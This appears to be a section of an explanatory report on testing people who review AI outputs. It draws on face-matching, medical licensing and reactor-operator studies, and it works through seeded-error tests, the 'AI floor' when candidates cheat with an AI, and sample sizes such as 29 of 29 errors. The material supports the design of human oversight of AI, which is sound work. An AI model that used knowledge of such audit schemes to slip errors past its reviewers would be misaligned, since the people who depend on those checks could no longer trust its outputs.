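Face comparison is closer to AI oversight, because police and passport offices use software to find possible matches and then have a person check them. The results of training in this field are much less encouraging.

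Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, tested 152 novices and 236 specialist trainees before and after four professional courses. The courses that lasted an hour or half a day did not improve accuracy, so the share of errors they removed was about zero. Yet 93 percent of the trainees believed they had improved. A three-day course produced small gains on some of the tests.

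The 93 percent figure is a good reason to distrust feedback forms. If a hospital asked its staff whether an AI course had helped, they would probably answer with an enthusiastic yes even if it hadn't.

Experience alone isn't much more effective. In *Passport officers' errors in face matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues had officers compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14 percent of the photographs that showed somebody else. They were no more accurate than students, and officers with longer service were no more accurate than newer ones.

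White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) then tested people working with software in *Error rates in users of automatic face recognition software*. The software searched a passport database and listed similar faces, and people had to decide whether any of them was the person in question. Students made errors on more than half of the lists for adults, and passport officers who used the system every day did no better. Specialist facial examiners, who had much more training and experience, were 20 percentage points more accurate, which means they made roughly 40 percent fewer errors if the others were wrong about half the time.

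Agencies may choose people with a talent for faces to become examiners, so, as with senior radiologists, that 40 percent can't be treated as the share due to training. The passport officers differed so widely in ability that choosing the right people might help more than a training course would.

Immediate feedback has looked promising as a training method. White, Kemp and colleagues found in *Feedback training for facial image comparison* (2014) that people matched faces more accurately after practice in which they learned at once whether each answer was right. The benefit carried over to faces they had not seen before. Passport officers rarely get such feedback at work, because an impostor they let through on a valid passport won't reveal the mistake.

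### Licences for doctors and reactor operators

A licensing exam is useful if people who do better on it also do better at work. Norcini, Boulet and colleagues (2014) tested this in *The relationship between licensing examination performance and the outcomes of care by international medical school graduates*. They compared doctors' scores on part of the American licensing exam with deaths among their patients in about 61,000 Pennsylvania hospital stays for heart attacks or heart failure. A score one standard deviation higher went with a 4 percent lower risk of death, for example 9.6 deaths per 100 patients instead of 10.

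The effect is small per patient but adds up over thousands of patients. It doesn't show that studying for the exam saved anyone, because high scorers may have been more able or careful to begin with. It shows even less about how unlicensed people would have performed, because all the doctors in the comparison had passed. Still, no AI certificate has even this much evidence behind it.

Reactor operators in the United States take tests that more closely resemble oversight. Much like AI reviewers, they supervise equipment that mostly runs itself and must recognise when it has gone wrong. To get a licence, they must pass a written exam and an operating test, which includes handling faults in a simulator. They then take an operating test every year and a written exam at least every two years.

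Nobody may operate a commercial reactor without a licence, so there are no unlicensed operators to compare with licensed ones. Serious accidents are also too rare to show which crews would handle them best. The nuclear industry is a good model for running regular tests with simulated failures, but its safety record cannot show how many errors the tests prevent.

### How a test of reviewers would work

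In one format of the test that Peh and colleagues describe, the candidate checks an AI's draft against source material. Software inserts errors into the finished draft. The researchers had first asked the AI to include a falsehood, but it refused all five times. The inserted errors imitate common faults in machine-written summaries, such as a claim that the source does not support or the omission of an important fact.

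The test scores candidates separately on correcting errors and on leaving correct statements alone, and they must do both to pass. Some of the correct statements are deliberately surprising, so that a candidate who objects to anything odd will lose points. A test for radiologists could include unusual but accurate AI marks for the same reason.

After candidates hand in their work, they answer questions about it without the AI. This could identify people who look at the evidence without taking it in, as some of the Berlin students did.

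Candidates might also cheat by having an AI do the checking. In simulations, when an AI received a faulty draft together with the source, it corrected every error in all 15 attempts. Peh and colleagues call the success rate of the best such shortcut the "AI floor". If c is the floor and F is the chance that a candidate has the skill to do the task, then the chance of passing is

P = c + (1 − c)F

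A floor of 0.5 means that a person with no skill has a 50% chance of passing a task. An examiner then needs about three times as many tasks to measure skill as precisely as with a floor of zero. If an AI reliably finds a certain kind of error, an employer might wonder why a person still checks for it.

The proportion of errors has to be realistic too. Peh and colleagues use signal detection theory to calculate how strong the evidence should be before a reviewer objects. If a miss and a wrong override matter equally, the best threshold is

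β = correct outputs / wrong outputs

Here, an objection is justified when the reviewer's impression is at least β times as likely with a wrong output as with a correct one. When half of the outputs are wrong, β is 1, so any impression that points towards an error justifies an objection. When one in ten is wrong, β is 9. Someone who does well on a test full of errors may keep the same threshold at work and object far too often, or may raise it and miss errors like those they caught on the test.

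### Twenty-nine errors out of 29

Suppose that a hospital wants to be 95 percent confident that a reviewer misses fewer than 10 percent of the AI's errors. A reviewer who misses exactly 10 percent has a 90 percent chance of catching each one. The chance that this person catches n seeded errors in a row is 0.9 to the power n, if the errors are equally hard and independent of each other. The hospital needs the smallest n that brings that chance below 5 percent:

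0.9²⁸ ≈ 0.052

0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047

The reviewer must therefore catch 29 errors out of 29. The same formula gives the number of trials Peh and colleagues need to show that an AI shortcut works less than 10 percent of the time. For the hospital to show that a reviewer misses fewer than 5 percent of errors, the reviewer would need to catch 59 out of 59.

Catching nine out of nine errors proves little, since someone who misses a quarter of all errors would do so about one time in thirteen.

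Many good reviewers would fail the 29-error test. Someone who misses 5 percent of errors, half the limit, will catch all 29 only 23 percent of the time. Even someone who misses 2 percent will fail nearly half the time. The hospital could allow one miss, but the test would then need 46 errors, or 61 if it allowed two. These longer tests give competent reviewers a better chance of passing without making it easier for those who miss more than the limit.

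Letting people retake the test until they pass would weaken it. A reviewer who misses 10 percent of errors has about a 5 percent chance of passing on one attempt, but a 13 percent chance of passing within three.

The 29 errors in a test could also all be of one easy kind. In the experiment on company emissions figures, people caught most slips, such as confused digits, but missed most figures that broke the definitions. Passing a test made up only of slips would therefore not show that a person can catch figures that break the definitions. Peh and colleagues note that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another, so a test needs many different tasks. A hospital that wanted the same 95 percent confidence about each of three kinds of error would need a test with 87 errors, 29 of each kind.

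Realistic error rates make the test much longer. If one output in ten is wrong, a test with 29 errors requires 290 cases. A physician who takes ten minutes per case would need about 48 hours. A Snapchat moderator who takes 18 seconds per post would need 87 minutes. The other 261 cases show how often the reviewer overrides correct outputs.

### Seeded errors during ordinary work

Employers could avoid a 48-hour exam by spreading the seeded errors over ordinary work, as airports do. If one post in a hundred contained a seeded error, a moderator who reviews 400 posts a day would see 29 of these errors in just over seven days. This would also measure how people perform when they are tired and busy, which an exam in a quiet room cannot do.

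Seeding test errors is riskier in a hospital than at an airport, where the dangerous object exists only on the screen. If a doctor accepts a false drug recommendation, the software has to reveal and cancel it before the order reaches the pharmacy. Doctors might also start to suspect that every odd recommendation is a test, and ignore a correct one. Hospitals could most safely begin by mixing copies of old cases into a queue of second readings that no patient is waiting for. Platforms already audit samples of moderators' decisions, so they would mainly need to add posts that the classifier is known to have gotten wrong.

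The results would also go out of date. Peh and colleagues recheck every task when the model changes because they treat it as a different test. In one task, adding six facts to the materials cut how often the AI made a particular mistake from 9 in 10 to 4 in 10, though what a person had to do stayed the same. Passing a test with an earlier system therefore does not show whether a reviewer can catch the mistakes of an upgraded one.

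A certificate would still need checking against real work. Peh and colleagues propose comparing test results with supervisors' opinions of candidates' work, but supervisors overlook errors too, and may prefer candidates who work fast and seldom object. The number of seeded errors a reviewer catches would be a better standard. An employer could give the test to 200 reviewers, withhold the scores from their managers, and count how many seeded errors each reviewer caught over the following six months. If those who passed caught no more than those who failed, the employer could stop paying for the certificate.
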